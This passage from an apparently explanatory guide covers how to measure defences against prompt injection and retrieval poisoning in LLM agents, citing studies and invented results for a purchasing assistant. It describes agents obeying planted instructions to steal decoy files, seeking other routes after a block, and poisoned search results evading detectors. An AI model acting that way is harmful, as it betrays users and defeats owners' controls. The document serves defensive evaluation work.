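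In most of the competition's scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and hid it from the user in its reply. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the action about 16% of the time and met the remaining conditions in about 53% of those cases, which gives the reported success rate of 8.5%. For the purchasing assistant, a payment to a stranger is a loss even if the reply mentions it. The test should count the payment, using the bank log as evidence, and record separately whether the buyer could have noticed it.

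### Repeating runs and testing again

The same attack can fail on one run and succeed on the next. In *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer*, Han (2026) gave models identical contexts 20 times each and sometimes got both refusals and obedience. Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, and many failed. If an attack works half the time, a single run has a 50% chance of missing it, but five runs have only a 3% chance.

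Even 20 failed attempts in a row are weak evidence that a defence is safe against an attack. An attack that works 14% of the time has a 5% chance of failing 20 times in a row. Ruling out a 1% success rate with the same confidence takes about 300 failed attempts, and those attempts don't test any other attack. When time is limited, it is usually better to try a wide range of attacks a few times each, then repeat the most promising ones many times.

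Any change of model calls for a new test, because a newer model isn't always safer. Shi and colleagues, who had tested successive versions of Gemini since early 2024, found that robustness hadn't improved in step with general ability, and that some models that followed instructions better were easier to attack. On the attacks collected in the competition, though, the success rate fell from 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 16% for Gemini 3 Pro.

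A new encoder changes which records a search returns, so the office has to repeat its attacks on the document store and reset every threshold that compares embeddings. New agent software can also change how often attacks succeed. With the same five language models, Han measured an attack success rate of 12% for one agent program and 45% for another. After any of these changes, the office can rerun its saved attacks as a quick check for known weaknesses, and should then search for new attacks that work against the new version.

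### Stopping the attacker without helping the user

Suppose a planted record gives the wrong voltage for a pump. The attack has failed if the assistant doesn't repeat that voltage, but the buyer may still get another wrong voltage or no answer.

The next table shows invented results for 100 attacked queries. Defence A removes suspect passages, then answers from the rest. Defence B stops whenever a check raises an alarm.

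| System | Attacker's answer | Correct answer | Another wrong answer | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 60 | 30 | 8 | 2 |
| Defence A | 10 | 70 | 15 | 5 |
| Defence B | 10 | 28 | 7 | 55 |

Both defences lower the attack success rate from 60% to 10%. The buyer gets the correct answer 70 times with Defence A but 28 times with Defence B, which is fewer than with no defence. If a competitor only wants the assistant to stop answering questions about a rival's pump, that attack succeeds in more than half of the queries with Defence B.

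With Defence A, the assistant gives more of the other wrong answers, perhaps because the defence deleted something the assistant needed. These wrong answers can be worse than refusals, since a buyer who gets a refusal knows to look elsewhere.

Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, found that a defence can also create new failures. They tested adapted versions of published defences on 100 questions from HotpotQA, with one poisoned passage per question. For each question, they compared answers from clean and poisoned search results, with and without the defence. Without a defence, 60 answers contained the attacker's chosen text. With TrustRAG, which filters suspicious passages and tries to resolve contradictions, the number was still 60. TrustRAG removed the attacker's text from 20 answers, but the text appeared in 20 others that hadn't contained it without the defence.

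A keyword method based on RobustRAG also ended at 60. On clean search results, some answers contained the attacker's text by chance. The keyword method lowered the number of such answers from 17 to 7, while TrustRAG raised it to 29.

Measuring only the effect of the poisoning would make TrustRAG's increase look like protection:

- Without a defence, poisoning adds 60 − 17 = 43 answers containing the attacker's text.
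- With TrustRAG, it adds 60 − 29 = 31.

The apparent improvement of 12 comes entirely from the higher count on clean results. The owner therefore needs to see all four counts.

However, searching for the attacker's text is a crude way to score answers. When Dahal and Xiong read the 40 answers that TrustRAG had changed, they confirmed 16 of the 20 removals but only 6 of the 20 additions. The other 14 answers mentioned the attacker's text while doubting or rejecting it. When a language model was used to count only the answers that endorsed the attacker's claim, there were 35 without a defence, 34 with the keyword method and 11 with TrustRAG.

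Even this doesn't show that users got correct answers. The judge couldn't decide whether TrustRAG's answers to 147 of 200 clean HotpotQA questions were correct, so TrustRAG's effect on usefulness remains unknown. Testing the purchasing assistant on questions with short, checkable answers, such as a voltage or a part number, would avoid much of this uncertainty.

Tests should also vary the number of planted passages. Two detectors that look for unusual differences between retrieval scores each caught 59 of 60 successful attacks with one planted passage per question. With five, neither caught any of the 96 successful attacks, because all five search results came from the attacker and there were no legitimate passages left for comparison.

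### Which part of the defence worked

An owner can't tell from a low attack success rate which part of the system to improve. Han recorded everything that passed between three agent programs and five language models while a remote agent tried to steal decoy files. The remote agent tried each of three attacks 20 times on each of the 15 combinations, for a total of 900 runs.

| What happened | Runs | Share (%) |
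|---|---|---|
| The model refused | 451 | 50.1 |
| The model began, then stopped by itself | 124 | 13.8 |
| The model obeyed fully, but the agent program blocked the action | 82 | 9.1 |
| The attack succeeded | 243 | 27.0 |

The agent programs' own controls stopped 9.1% of all attacks, but most attacks never reached them. Of the 325 attacks that the models obeyed in full, the controls blocked 82, or 25%. In one combination of model and agent program, the model obeyed the attack in all 20 runs and the program stopped it from succeeding each time. After a block, models often tried another route to the same result, so a control has to cover every route.

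Labelling untrusted content may also make attacks less likely to succeed. One agent program marked messages from other agents as untrusted. When Han replaced this label with a neutral one, attack success rose from 0 to 60% in 20 runs. Adding a warning label to a malicious tool's description lowered attack success from 95% to 0. Han chose the combination of attack and model for these tests because it had shown the largest differences, so the effect is probably smaller for other combinations. The study included no harmless requests, so it didn't measure how many useful tools or messages a model would refuse because of the labels.

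Han designed the attacks to produce a range of outcomes, and they followed a fixed procedure instead of adapting to the target's replies, so the 27% isn't an estimate of real risk. For scoring, an AI agent judged every run twice, and a person had to settle the 94 runs (10.4%) where the two judgments differed or one was inconclusive.

The purchasing office could keep a similar log, recording whether the cleaner, the probe, the second check, the model's refusal or the payment rule stopped each attack. An attack stopped by an early check doesn't reach the later ones, so the office should also repeat some attacks with one check switched off at a time to see what each adds.

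### What the defence costs

The owner should record lost tasks, refusals, delay, computation and human review during ordinary work. Suppose, again with invented figures, that Defences A and B each handle 200 legitimate tasks a day. Defence A makes two extra model calls per task, each taking three seconds. Defence B makes none, but a buyer spends three minutes on every refusal.

| Cost per day | No defence | Defence A | Defence B |
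|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 180 | 174 | 158 |
| Tasks refused | 2 | 4 | 30 |
| Added delay per task (seconds) | 0 | 6 | 0.2 |
| Extra model calls | 0 | 400 | 0 |
| Human review (minutes) | 6 | 12 | 90 |

Attacks still succeed 10% of the time against either defence. Defence B is faster and needs less computation, but it completes 16 fewer tasks and takes 78 more minutes of a buyer's day. If a model call costs one cent, Defence A's extra calls cost $4, probably much less than the buyer's time is worth. Defence B could be the better choice for an agent that has to respond within a second, or one whose model calls are much more expensive.

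Lost tasks and refusals need separate rows because the two counts can differ. With Defence B, the assistant refuses 28 more tasks than it does undefended but completes only 22 fewer, because it would have failed some of the refused tasks anyway. A task should count as completed only if the result is correct, such as an order for the right pump at the right price.

The owner should record the slowest tasks as well as the average delay. If 190 tasks take one extra second and ten take 100, the average delay is about six seconds, but ten buyers wait more than a minute and a half. The owner should also measure time and computation separately for attacked tasks, because an agent that keeps retrying after a block can use far more of both. Han found that some combinations of agent program and model ran excessively long or used unusually many tokens during the attacks.

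Human reviewers can carefully check only a limited number of refusals. A buyer with 30 to check can read each one, but with 300 they may start approving them without reading. The test should include reviewers working at the expected daily volume, with a few real attacks among the false alarms, and count how many of the attacks they approve.

The office could use Defence A for comparing pumps and Defence B for payments, where stopping a transfer to the wrong account is worth three minutes of a buyer's time.
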